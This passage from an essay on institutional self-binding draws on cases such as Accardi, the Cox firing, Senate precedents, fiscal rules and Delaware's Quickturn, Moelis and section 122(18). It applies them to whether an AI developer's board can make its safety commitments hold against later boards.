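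In *Winstar*, the government argued that regulators could not have promised to stop Congress from changing the law. Justice David Souter, in the leading opinion, agreed that Congress remained free to change the law, but read the agreements as promises about who would bear the loss if it did. Seven of the nine justices held the government liable for breach. One of the three institutions, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million. The justices relied on the ordinary law of contract. Posner and Vermeule describe *Winstar* as a case about the Contracts Clause, but that clause restrains only the states.

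Posner and Vermeule regard contracts and entrenched statutes as similar in theory, since both burden later legislatures, contracts financially and entrenched statutes politically. *Winstar* suggests why the law has been readier to accept contracts. Congress got the banking policy it wanted in 1989, and the public paid for it later. An entrenched statute would have prevented a simple majority from enacting that policy. The other party to a contract may also agree to end it, perhaps for a payment, whereas nobody has authority to release a legislature from an entrenched statute.

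Contracts can still burden successors heavily, as Jefferson feared. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to a private company for 75 years for about $1.15 billion. The city has to compensate the company when it takes metered spaces out of use, and council members who were not yet born in 2008 will have to budget for that.

A commitment is more likely to outlast the people who made it if they made it in the body's name and if someone can still enforce it after they leave. A chief executive who tells her staff that she will never approve a certain product has stated only her own intention, so her successor doesn't break a promise by approving it. Some promises by the heads of AI developers have lapsed this way. A board resolution belongs to the company, but nobody outside the company can enforce it.

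If the company instead signs a contract with a hospital, promising to supply the product only with the safeguard, the promise binds the company itself, so the hospital can hold any later board to it. But the hospital can also waive the safeguard, and may well do so if it wants the product sooner. People elsewhere whom the product might harm have no claim under the contract unless its terms or the law give them one.

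## What a rule does until it is repealed

Nobody outside the company can enforce the board's resolution on hazardous products, and any four directors can repeal it. Until they repeal it, it governs what the company's officers may do. American courts have turned this third sense of "bound" into a legal doctrine, mostly in cases about officials who write the regulations for their own departments.

### The *Accardi* doctrine

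Joseph Accardi entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa, and in 1947 the government began proceedings to deport him. A statute allowed the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, to suspend deportations like his. The Attorney General's regulations gave this decision to a Board of Immigration Appeals and told it to use its own discretion, although he appointed its members and could dismiss them at any time. In October 1952 the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport a number of "unsavory characters". Accardi claimed his name was on a confidential list of a hundred such people, and that the Board had seen the list before turning him down.

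In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held five to four that Accardi should have a chance to prove that the Attorney General had dictated the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision in his case. The Attorney General could amend his regulations, but while they remained in force he had denied himself the right to sidestep the Board or dictate its decision. Robert Jackson wrote for the four dissenters that the Board was part of the Attorney General's own office, so its decisions were legally his, and nobody could challenge one by showing that he had put too much pressure on his own staff.

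Jackson's argument resembles Hobbes's, because it treats an official who could take back the power to decide as if he had already done so. The majority's view seems better. The Attorney General could have taken the power back openly, for every applicant, by amending the regulation, but until he did, he could not ignore it for one man.

The victory did Accardi little good. The trial judge heard the Board's members testify and found that they had decided freely, and the Supreme Court accepted this finding in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). There turned out to be no list as such, and only one of the five members definitely knew before the decision that the deportation programme covered Accardi. Hugo Black, dissenting, thought it impossible that officials who held their jobs at the Attorney General's pleasure did not know what he wanted. The doctrine could make the Attorney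 General leave the decision to the Board without making the Board independent of him. A chief executive who has to leave release decisions to a safety committee but picks its members is in much the same position.

Later cases applied the doctrine to dismissals. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the firing of a diplomat because the Secretary of State had not followed his own department's regulations. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Court did the same for an Interior Department employee. The department could have dismissed him without giving a reason, but it chose an optional procedure and so had to follow it.

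### The Watergate special prosecutor

The doctrine had its most famous test during the Watergate scandal. In May 1973 Elliot Richardson, President Nixon's nominee for Attorney General, agreed with senators on the terms for an independent prosecutor to investigate the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices and related crimes. He issued the terms as a regulation that barred anyone from removing the prosecutor except for "extraordinary improprieties". Richardson then appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor.

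Cox demanded tape recordings of Nixon's conversations, and on 20 October Nixon ordered Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the next in line, signed the letter dismissing Cox. Three days later Bork revoked the regulation and backdated the revocation to 21 October, which was still a day after the firing.

In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the United States District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on Cox's dismissal. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three members of Congress had brought the suit. Gesell removed Nader from the case because he had no legal stake in it, but allowed the members of Congress to continue. Bork's side admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety. Gesell wrote that the Attorney General could have fired Cox at any time and for any reason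 if the regulation had not existed, but he ruled the firing illegal because the regulation was in force.

Bork's lawyers argued that the revocation had in any case removed Cox on 23 October. Gesell rejected this too, reasoning that an agency may revoke its regulations, but not arbitrarily, and that Bork had brought back an almost identical regulation less than three weeks later. He called the revocation a "ruse" to get rid of Cox while keeping his office. He also pointed to a clause under which the prosecutor would continue until he judged his work complete or agreed a finishing date with the Attorney General. Gesell read this as barring the Attorney General from abolishing the office without the prosecutor's consent, and saw no reason why an Attorney General could not limit "himself and his successors" in this way.

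The Justice Department defended Bork's conduct again when President Reagan nominated him to the Supreme Court. It argued in its summary of events (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Robert Bork Nomination*, 1987) that firing Cox had automatically amended the regulation. Bork had made the same argument at a press conference in 1973 and dismissed objections to it as a "legalism". The argument is somewhat plausible, as it was for Hobbes's monarch, because one person could both amend the rule and dismiss the prosecutor. But if every breach by the person who can amend a rule counted as an amendment, he could never break it, and Accardi would have had no case.

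The ruling had little practical effect. Cox had not asked for his job back, so Gesell refused to reinstate him and only declared the dismissal illegal. An appeals court later vacated the judgment as moot, because no live dispute remained, so the judgment has no authority as a precedent. Gesell's main point does not depend on the judgment, since it follows from *Accardi* and the dismissal cases. His suggestion that an Attorney General can bind his successors by regulation has much less support.

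Leon Jaworski replaced Cox under the new regulation, which added a requirement that the President obtain the consensus of eight congressional leaders before removing him. In April 1974 Jaworski obtained a subpoena for more tapes. Nixon's lawyers replied that the courts had no authority to decide a dispute between the President and a subordinate, which they compared to one between two committees of Congress.

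The Supreme Court rejected this argument 8–0 in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The regulation explicitly gave the prosecutor power to contest the President's claims of confidentiality. The Court acknowledged that the Attorney General could in theory amend or revoke the regulation, but he had not done so, and it bound the executive branch while it remained in force. Nixon had to hand over the tapes, and he resigned sixteen days after the decision.

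Nixon did not have the regulation revoked, probably because of the reaction to Cox's dismissal in October. Western Union reported 71,000 telegrams to Washington in the 36 hours after the dismissal, and members of the House soon introduced at least 22 resolutions on impeachment. The Los Angeles Times' *Take the Watergate Label Off Bork* recalls that Nixon's chief of staff spoke of a "firestorm" that forced the President to accept a new prosecutor. While the regulation stood, Nixon could not quietly ignore Jaworski, and public anger made it dangerous to revoke.

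Gesell held that the promises to the Senate had no legal effect, yet Richardson and Ruckelshaus both gave up their jobs rather than break them. Bork had made no such promise, and according to the department's summary he did not consider himself bound by theirs. The summary was meant to help his nomination, but this part is consistent with what all three men did. Nixon only had to go down the line of succession until he reached someone who had not made the promise.

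More recent special counsels have similar protection. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, only the Attorney General personally may remove a special counsel, and only for misconduct or other good cause. The Attorney General must give the specific reason in writing. Another regulation, *Notification and reports by the Attorney General*, also requires him to explain the removal to senior members of both parties in Congress.

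In *United States v. Concord Management* (2018), a company accused of interfering in the 2016 election argued that regulations restricting the special counsel's removal made him too independent for an Attorney General to appoint. The judge answered in the *Memorandum Opinion* that the Acting Attorney General could rescind or revise the regulations, and so in effect remove the special counsel at will. That power was part of the reason the appointment was lawful.

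### When a commitment holds

Nixon's position suggests a simple model. Let *G* be what a body gains by reversing its commitment and *C* be what it loses by doing so. The commitment holds when *G* is smaller than *C*.

Suppose the safeguard in the seven-member board's resolution will take ten months to build, and the product would earn $1 million a month if the company released it now. Reversing the resolution is then worth $10 million to the company. This figure leaves out any harm the product does to other people, which was the reason for adopting the resolution. If four directors want to reverse it and need only a vote, reversing costs almost nothing and the resolution fails.

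The board could add three protections. It could require three months' notice of any change, which would cost the company $3 million in early sales. It could promise to publish a reason for any change, and some customers might cancel orders worth $4 million after reading it. It could also raise the threshold from four votes to six. The four directors would then have to win over two colleagues, who might insist on extra testing that costs another $4 million.

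| Protections in force | Reversal cost | Net gain from reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | $0 | $10 million |
| Vote and notice | $3 million | $7 million |
| Vote, notice and published reason | $7 million | $3 million |
| All of these, with six votes needed | $11 million | –$1 million |

The resolution holds only with all three protections in place, and each hinders reversal differently. Notice delays every reversal equally, including a sensible one. Having to publish a reason is less of a deterrent when the reason is good, since customers may stay if tests have shown that the safeguard is useless. The effect of a higher threshold depends on who sits on the board. It is no obstacle if all seven directors want to reverse, but two directors who refuse can block the reversal no matter how much money they are offered.

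The margin can also disappear when the board has more to gain from reversal, because some of the costs stay fixed. If demand doubles, so that each month of sales is worth $2 million, reversal gains $20 million. The notice period now costs $6 million, but the lost orders and the extra testing still cost $4 million each. The total cost is $14 million, so the board reverses.

All this assumes that the protections stay in place. If four votes can change them, four directors can use one meeting to cut the notice period to a day, drop the duty to publish a reason and restore the four-vote threshold, then repeal the resolution the next day. If hardly anyone outside notices, this might cost the equivalent of $500,000, counting legal fees and uncomfortable conversations, and the company keeps almost all of its $10 million.

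The cost of reversing a rule is therefore the cost of the cheapest route, which may not be the one the drafters had in mind. This resembles two-step repeal, except that the first step lowers the cost of reversal instead of the number of votes required. As with two-step repeal, part of the remedy is to make each protection apply to its own removal, so that shortening the notice period would take three months' notice. The other remedy depends on customers recognizing the first meeting as preparation for the second. If they do, they will cancel their orders then, and shortening the notice period will itself lose the company business. A protection that the board cannot amend avoids the problem. One example is California's requirement that large AI developers publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks.

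### Why the temptation arises

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) that the gain from reversing a commitment can come from the commitment itself. Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. But if people build houses anyway, its best option is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted.

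The government's best choice in this example changes because other people have acted in the meantime. Its goals stay the same, and it is neither weak-willed nor badly informed. Kydland and Prescott argued that monetary policy has the same structure. Once workers and firms have agreed wages expecting low inflation, a little extra inflation can raise employment, so a government that is free to choose will be tempted to create it. Workers and firms learn to expect this and agree higher wages, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

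The board may face a version of this problem. Hospitals might retrain their staff and replace their equipment because the company has promised a safeguard. They then cannot easily switch to a competitor, so the company has more to gain by dropping the safeguard. Hospitals that expect this will not buy the product. If the board could bind itself to keep the safeguard, it would make those sales.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that changing the rules should be difficult and slow except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress might legislate rules for economic policy that take effect only after a two-year delay. The delay works because most of the gain from surprising people is gone by the time the change takes effect. But Congress would also have to keep the two-year rule, and the exception for emergencies gives someone the power to decide what counts as one.

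Many economists responded by proposing to give monetary policy to an independent central bank. In one version, the government would sign a contract that penalises the central banker for inflation. Bennett McCallum objected in "Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence" (1995) that such a contract merely relocates the problem. The government has to enforce the contract, and once wages are set, it has the same reason to waive the penalty as it had to create inflation itself. McCallum also thought a central bank might choose not to exploit people's expectations, since it can see that the attempt fails in the long run.

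McCallum's objection applies to any body that hands its commitment to an institution it controls. If the board creates a safety committee that it can overrule by four votes, the temptation to repeal the resolution becomes a temptation to overrule the committee. He is right that delegation does not remove the incentive to reverse, but it can make reversal slower or more public. New Zealand's government and central bank, for example, set their inflation target in a published agreement. When a new coalition wanted a looser target in 1996, it had to negotiate a new agreement, which raised the upper limit from 2 to 3 per cent in full view of the financial markets.

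Daryl Levinson's "Parchment and Politics" (2011) addresses the same problem for constitutions, asking why powerful politicians obey constitutional limits at all. If they obey because courts enforce the limits, we still have to explain why they obey courts. Levinson argues that once a rule is in place, people build careers, organisations and plans around it, and so come to have a stake in keeping it. He thinks ordinary policies can become durable in the same way, without any special legal status. His later article with Benjamin Sachs questioned the line between formal and functional entrenchment.

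Social Security, the American pension system, has lasted even though Congress can legally repeal it at any time. The Act of 1935 reserves to Congress the right to alter, amend or repeal any part of it, and in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court held that workers who have paid in have no property right to their benefits. Yet tens of millions of people receive payments and expect to go on receiving them, so no Congress has come close to abolishing the programme. Congress has trimmed it, for instance in 1983, when it voted to raise the full retirement age gradually from 65 to 67.

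Levinson's account answers McCallum better than another layer of institutions would, because no single body has to enforce the commitment. But it also implies that a rule is weakest just after its adoption, when few people depend on it, and that the people who come to depend on it may care about something other than its purpose. A company's safety staff may defend a procedure because their jobs depend on it, while customers who want the product sooner may lobby to drop it.

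### The United States Senate

The Senate has repeatedly changed its own practice by simple majority, although its written rules require two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a rule change. A senator raises a point of order that contradicts the rule. The presiding officer rejects it, a majority votes to overturn that decision, and the result becomes a precedent that the Senate follows. Votes in 2013 and 2017 removed the sixty-vote requirement for nominations this way, and more such votes followed.

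| Year | What changed | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A simple majority can end debate on most nominations | 52–48 |
| 2017 | The same for Supreme Court nominations | 52–48 |
| 2019 | Up to 2 hours of further debate instead of 30 for most lower-level nominees | 51–48 |
| 2025 | The Senate can consider many lower-level nominees as a group | 53–45 |

The 2019 change shows most clearly how little the formal threshold mattered. Senate Republicans first tried to shorten debate through a resolution and got 51 votes, nine short of the sixty they needed to proceed. The next day they used the other method, and 51 votes were enough. In 2025, a week after that year's change, they confirmed 48 nominees in a single vote.

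These reversals did have drawbacks, but many came later. Democrats made the first change in 2013 to get President Obama's nominees confirmed, and after 2016 they could not block President Trump's. Their precedent also made the next step easier for Republicans to defend. A party that expects to be in the minority again should consider these later effects before it reverses a rule, although senators seem to have given them less weight than confirming the nominees in front of them.

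The sixty-vote requirement for ordinary legislation survived all four changes. In January 2022 Democratic leaders tried to make an exception for a voting-rights bill and lost by 48 votes to 52, because two of their own senators opposed it. Levinson's theory could explain why the requirement survived, since both parties have used it to block laws they dislike, and individual senators gain bargaining power from it. But it may have survived only because the majority was two votes short that year.

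We can't calculate from these votes how often the Senate's rules hold, because party leaders usually call a vote to change a rule only when they expect to win it. In 2005 Republicans threatened to end the sixty-vote requirement for judges, and fourteen senators from both parties prevented this with a compromise that let several disputed nominees through. The Senate never voted on that change, and we can't tell how many other times a majority considered changing a rule and decided against it. A threat to repeal a rule can also win concessions while the rule stays intact.

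### Budget rules

Congress has found it even easier to excuse itself from its budget rules. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO) requires that new laws on taxes and benefit programmes, taken together, not add to the deficit. The budget office keeps a running tally, and if it shows a shortfall at the end of the year, the president must order automatic cuts to programmes including Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people. No president had ordered these cuts by the end of 2025.

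Congress avoided the spending cuts that PAYGO required by passing new laws, not by paying for the ones it had already passed. Official estimates put the cost of the 2017 tax cuts at about $1.5 trillion over ten years. Within days of passing them, Congress excluded them from the PAYGO tally through a short-term spending bill, which passed the Senate by 66 votes to 32. It twice postponed the spending cuts that the pandemic relief act of 2021 would have triggered, then cancelled them. In November 2025 it prevented the spending cuts due under that year's tax law. Like the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, PAYGO could not stop a majority from passing another law.

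PAYGO's penalty does little to deter expensive bills because it is so harmful that neither side wants it imposed. Opponents of the 2017 tax cuts could have refused to support the waiver, but the automatic cuts would have fallen on Medicare patients, whom they wanted to protect. PAYGO may still have discouraged some smaller bills, because members had to find savings or ask for an exemption. We cannot tell from the absence of automatic cuts how many expensive bills were never proposed.

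A government cannot change the European Union's fiscal rules alone, which should make them harder to escape. The rules limit a country's annual deficit to 3 per cent of its national income and require its public debt to be at most 60 per cent or falling. In November 2003, after France and Germany had exceeded the deficit limit, the Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to move towards sanctions. The Council of national finance ministers suspended the procedure instead.

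The Commission sued, and in 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision. The judges held that the Council had discretion within the procedure but could not abandon it and make up another. This is close to the *Accardi* doctrine, applied to a body of governments judging one another. In 2005 the governments amended the rules to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines, as the Attorney General could have amended his. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits, but it set their fines at zero.

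EU member states have met the EU's main numerical budget rules only a little more than half the time since 1998, according to staff of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission. The economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2015) studied national rules in eleven EU countries and also found compliance in about half of all years. But he found that budgets tended to move towards the limits after governments adopted the rules, even where they did not reach them. A rule that governments often break may therefore still influence them.

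It is harder to establish how much a fiscal rule affects deficits, because countries whose voters and politicians dislike deficits are more likely to adopt strict rules and would probably have had smaller deficits anyway. Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues (2018) reviewed thirty studies of fiscal rules and found that most reported smaller deficits, but that the evidence was weaker in studies that tried to correct for this problem. Compliance rates can overstate or understate a rule's influence, since a government may meet a limit easily in a boom and break it in a recession that would have forced any government to borrow.

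### Germany's debt brake

Germany wrote its "debt brake" into the constitution in 2009. It limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35 per cent of national income, except in emergencies. Parliament used the emergency exception from 2020 to 2023, first because of the pandemic. The Federal Constitutional Court enforced the limit in November 2023 by striking down the government's transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund. The governing coalition then struggled to agree on a budget and collapsed a year later.

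So the rule had force while it lasted, partly because a court outside parliament applied it. Changing the rule required a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the February 2025 election, the far-right AfD and the Left, which both opposed the planned increase in military borrowing, won 216 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, the lower house. That was just over a third, enough to block a constitutional amendment if both parties voted against it.

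The old Bundestag remained in office until the new one met. Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats had won the election after campaigning to keep the debt brake, negotiated an amendment with the Social Democrats and brought it to the outgoing members. The amendment exempted most defence spending above 1 per cent of national income from the brake, allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure, and let the states borrow a little. The two parties needed the Greens' votes for a two-thirds majority, and the Greens obtained €100 billion of the fund for climate projects. Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to stop the session, but the judges refused.

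On 18 March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment by 513 votes to 207, with 489 needed. The upper house approved it three days later with 53 of its 69 votes. In the model's terms, Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection had raised the gain from reversal, and the Greens' €100 billion was the price of the extra votes. By acting before the new members took their seats, the parties avoided a higher price, or perhaps a refusal. The new Bundestag met on 25 March under a looser rule than it might have been able to pass itself.

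## What company law lets a board promise about its future decisions

A company's board makes its rules under a law it did not write, and that law determines which of the board's promises bind a later board. For most large American companies, it is the law of Delaware, where about two-thirds of the 500 largest are incorporated, wherever they do business.

### The order of a company's rules

A Delaware company has several layers of rules, and a higher layer overrides a lower one where they conflict. The top layer is the *General Corporation Law* in the Delaware Code. The second is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which the founders file with the state to create the company. The third is the bylaws, which mostly govern meetings, elections and votes. The board's resolutions rank fourth, and the policies that executives issue rank last.

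| Rule | Who can change it | Usual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Delaware's legislature | Two-thirds of all members of each house |
| Charter | The board and the stockholders together | A majority of the board, then a majority of all voting shares |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and also the board if the charter allows it | A majority of the shares at a meeting, or a majority of the directors at one |
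| Board resolution | The board | A majority of the directors at a meeting |
| Published policy | The board, or the executives it has put in charge | None, unless the board requires one |

An AI developer's safety framework normally belongs in one of the bottom two rows. The company can usually rewrite it without asking the stockholders, and a sentence saying that only the board may change it is only an instruction from the board to its executives.

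The seven-member board added a line to its resolution on hazardous products: "Only six of seven members may change this resolution or this line." Under section 141(b) of the statute, a majority of the directors at a meeting acts for the board unless the charter or the bylaws require more. A resolution is neither, so the line has no legal effect, even though it also restricts changes to itself. Four directors can repeal it, or three if only four attend.

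The same words could work in the bylaws, and they would be even safer in the charter. If a charter requires a larger majority for some decision, section 242 of Delaware's statute lets only that same majority remove the requirement. Even if the drafter didn't think of two-step repeal, this rule in effect prevents a smaller majority from first removing the requirement and then making the decision.

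Stockholders can still replace directors who refuse to change a rule. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) reports that a Delaware court decided bylaws cannot require more than a majority of the votes to remove a director.

### One board and the next

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute says that a company "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Delaware's courts read this as a grant of power to every board, present and future. If today's directors could sign away some of their decisions, their successors would have less power than the statute gives them. The result is close to Dicey's rule that Parliament cannot bind its successors, except that a company's charter can override the Delaware rule.

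The courts also rely on *fiduciary duty*, a director's legal duty of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. Directors owe this duty every time they make a decision. A director who is barred from reconsidering a decision cannot use her judgement on it, even if circumstances have changed and the old decision would now harm the company.

Two cases from 1998 concern the *poison pill*, a device that boards use against unwanted takeovers. If a bidder acquires more than a set fraction of the company, often 15 per cent, every other stockholder may buy new shares at half price. This makes the bidder's shares worth much less, so bidders rarely go ahead unless the board cancels the pill. A bidder may therefore ask the stockholders to elect new directors who will cancel it.

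The luxury homebuilder Toll Brothers adopted a "dead hand" pill in June 1997 that would have defeated this tactic. Until 2007, only the directors then in office, or successors they had approved, could cancel it. In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* (1998), Vice Chancellor Jack Jacobs of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, refused to dismiss a stockholder's challenge to the pill. He reasoned that only a charter can give some directors more voting power than others, and that the pill would interfere with a future board's power to manage the company. He was deciding only whether the stockholder had a valid claim, so he did not strike the pill down.

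Toll Brothers had argued that the pill merely delegated a decision to some of the directors, as boards do when they set up a committee. Jacobs answered that a board can abolish its committee at any time, and so can any later board, whereas no later board could have ended the dead hand before 2007. A committee is lawful partly because the next board can abolish it, so putting one in charge of a safety rule gives the rule little protection from later boards.

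The Delaware Supreme Court went further that December in *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro*. Quickturn, which made equipment for testing chip designs, faced a hostile bid from a competitor, Mentor Graphics. Quickturn's directors replaced a dead-hand pill with a milder one. If the stockholders elected a new majority, the new board had to wait six months before it could cancel the pill to help sell the company to anyone who had backed its election. The old directors said they wanted new directors to learn what the company was worth before selling it.

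The Supreme Court held the six-month limit invalid because section 141(a) gives "any newly elected board" full power to manage the company, and only the charter can limit that power. The limit was invalid even though it was short and covered a single subject. In the same dispute, the trial court upheld a bylaw that let the old directors delay a stockholders' meeting by 90 to 100 days, and nobody appealed that part. The old board could delay its successors' election for about three months, but it could not limit their power once they were elected.

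Judges are suspicious of directors who fight off a takeover, since the directors may be trying to keep their jobs. A board that adopts a safety rule usually has no such motive, and a court might treat it more leniently. But the reasoning in *Quickturn* does not depend on motive. The court stressed that selling the company was a matter "of fundamental importance" to its stockholders. For a company whose business is building AI models, the decision to release one could well be as important.

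### Deals and bylaws that leave no way out

A board can also limit its own future choices while it remains in office. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), NCS, a struggling supplier of drugs to nursing homes, agreed to merge with Genesis. The merger agreement required NCS to put the deal to its stockholders even if the directors stopped supporting it. Two stockholders who together held most of the votes promised to vote for it, so it was certain to pass. The agreement had no *fiduciary out*, a clause that lets directors abandon a deal if their duty requires it. Omnicare then offered about twice as much. The directors withdrew their support for the Genesis deal but could not stop the vote.

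The Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the arrangement was unenforceable, because directors must keep exercising their duty after they sign a merger agreement. The dissenters pointed out that Genesis would not have made its offer without certainty, and that NCS had no better offer at the time. This is the usual argument for self-binding, and a strong one. NCS's directors could not have known that Omnicare would eventually pay $5.50 a share, against the $1.60 or so that Genesis had offered, so the higher price does not refute the dissenters. Trial judges have since read the decision narrowly, allowing deals that majority stockholders approved in writing within a day or so of signing.

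In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008), Jacobs, by then a member of the Delaware Supreme Court, considered an attempt by stockholders to bind their directors, whereas the directors in *Omnicare* had bound themselves. A union pension fund that held shares in CA, a software company, proposed a bylaw requiring the company to repay the reasonable campaign expenses of stockholders who got a candidate elected to the board in certain contests. The federal securities regulator asked the court whether stockholders could adopt such a bylaw and whether it would be lawful.

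Jacobs answered that stockholders could propose the bylaw because it concerned the process for electing directors. Bylaws may strictly regulate how a board decides. In 1985 the court had upheld one that let the board act only if every director attended and agreed. But bylaws may not dictate the decision itself, and Jacobs thought this one sometimes would. He imagined a competitor that gets its own people onto the board to obtain the company's secrets. The directors' duty might then require them to refuse to repay the competitor, yet the bylaw would force them to pay.

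The pension fund replied that the bylaw would relieve directors of any duty on this subject, so they could not breach it. Jacobs called this semantics. A better answer is that section 141(a) lets a charter, but not a bylaw, take a decision away from the board. Jacobs noted that the fund could seek a charter amendment or ask the legislature to change the law. In 2009 the legislature expressly allowed bylaws of this kind.

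A drafter can avoid the problem in *CA* by adding that directors may depart from the bylaw when their duty requires it. This exception seriously weakens a safety rule, because the directors the rule is supposed to restrain can decide when it no longer applies.

### Contracts and section 122(18)

Courts have never read section 141(a) to bar every contract that burdens later boards, since that would stop a company from taking out a ten-year loan. But they had not said clearly which contracts were acceptable. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster tried to do so in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024).

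Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014. He then had 96.8 per cent of the voting power, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also had a contract with the company that required the board to get his approval for major decisions in eighteen categories. Laster distinguished commercial contracts, where a restriction on the company comes with a loan or a supply of goods, from contracts whose main purpose is to settle who governs the company. He held that most of Moelis's approval rights were of the second kind and were invalid because they left the directors too little to decide for themselves. In a later case, the Delaware courts said a founder's right to approve large transactions could well be valid in a commercial agreement but was not valid in a governance agreement.

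The distinction is sensible, although it oddly means that Moelis could have had nearly all the same rights if the company had written them into its charter. Laster's ruling therefore still let a company give a founder a veto, but required it to do so in a public document that the stockholders have to vote to change.

Many companies had similar contracts with their founders or investors, and their lawyers wanted the law changed. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) became law on 17 July, less than five months after the ruling. More than fifty law professors had opposed it, mainly because it would let directors give away the board's authority without a stockholder vote. The Act added section 122(18), which allows a company to make contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The company may promise in such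 a contract not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. It must receive something in return, but the board decides how much is enough. A court will not enforce a term that contradicts the charter, or one that would be unlawful if it were in the charter.

This makes it much easier for a board to bind its successors, provided that the promise is made to someone else. But Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, points out that a charter provision can itself move power from the board to someone else, whereas these contracts only give the other party a remedy if the company breaks them. In the terms used earlier, a charter can disable the board, while a contract under section 122(18) leaves the company obliged to another party.

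A company may even have good reason to break its contract. In *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding* (2017), the Court of Chancery let a stockholder's claim proceed against directors who had sold off parts of the company to raise money it owed for buying back an investor's shares. Arnold & Porter explain that the directors' duty may sometimes require an "efficient breach", in which the company breaks its promise and pays damages because performing it would cost more. According to the summary that accompanied the 2024 Act, directors still owe their duties when they decide whether to perform such a contract.

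A company also cannot easily get the advantages of a charter provision by having its charter refer to another document. In *Seavitt v. N-able, Inc.* (2024), a company's charter made the board's powers subject to a separate agreement with its investors. The Court of Chancery held that this did not avoid section 141(a). A charter that required the company to follow "its safety policy, as amended from time to time" might well be open to the same objection, and it would restrain the board very little, since the board could amend the policy.

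The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on 20 January 2026 because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the founder's approval rights were valid. The delay would not have mattered if the rights had been *void*, meaning that they never had any legal force. The court held that they were at most *voidable*, meaning that they stood until someone successfully challenged them. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* that a provision is void only if the company had no lawful way of achieving the same thing. Moelis's company could have granted him the same rights in its charter, so the contract was not void.

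The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore neither approved nor rejected Laster's reading of section 141(a), and the new section has made that reading less important for contracts with stockholders. The reversal means that a promise a board had no authority to make may hold simply because nobody objected in time. Cooley expects the reversal to make challenges to such promises harder in practice (*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred*, 2026).

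### English companies

English law puts most of what Delaware divides between charter and bylaws into one document, the articles of association. Shareholders can amend the articles by a special resolution, which requires 75 per cent of the votes. The courts have long held that a company cannot contract out of this power.

The House of Lords applied the same principle to a company's power to issue shares in *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992). Four executives of a brick company in Northern Ireland and a bank, who together held all its shares, had agreed with one another and with the company that it would create no new shares unless they all consented in writing. The board later proposed to raise the company's share capital from £1,000 to £4 million, and Russell, one of the executives, went to court. The judges held that the company's own promise was unenforceable because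 it would have given up a power that Parliament had conferred. But the shareholders' promises to one another were valid, since shareholders may agree on how they will use their votes.

If all the shareholders have agreed to vote against a change, the company cannot make it, even though the company itself has made no enforceable promise. But the agreement binds only the people who signed it. In *Welton v Saffery* (1897), Lord Davey said that such contracts create personal obligations that do not bind anyone who later buys the shares. A board could not rely on one for long in a company whose shares change hands every day.

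The Companies Act 2006 gave shareholders a more durable option. Section 22 lets a company entrench provisions of its articles, for example by requiring 90 per cent of the votes or a particular person's consent to amend them. A company cannot make a provision unalterable, however, because the shareholders can still remove it if they all agree.

English law also gives directors more freedom than Delaware law does to limit their own discretion. In *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates* (1992), the club's directors had promised to support a developer's plans for its ground in return for a large payment to the club, and later wanted to oppose them. The Court of Appeal held them to the promise, reasoning that directors may commit themselves to future conduct if they honestly believe the contract is in the company's interests when they make it. Section 173 of the 2006 Act now contains a similar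 rule. This approach takes better account of why people make contracts than *Omnicare* does, because courts judge the directors' decision as of when the company got something for it.

### What public benefit status adds

A *public benefit corporation* is a company whose directors must by law balance profit with a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. In Delaware, the directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose.

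This status gives directors a good defence if stockholders complain that a safeguard costs too much, but it rarely obliges them to keep one. Under section 365, directors satisfy the duty to balance if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board will usually pass this test when it adopts an expensive safeguard, and will usually pass it again if it drops the safeguard two years later after reading a report on the cost.

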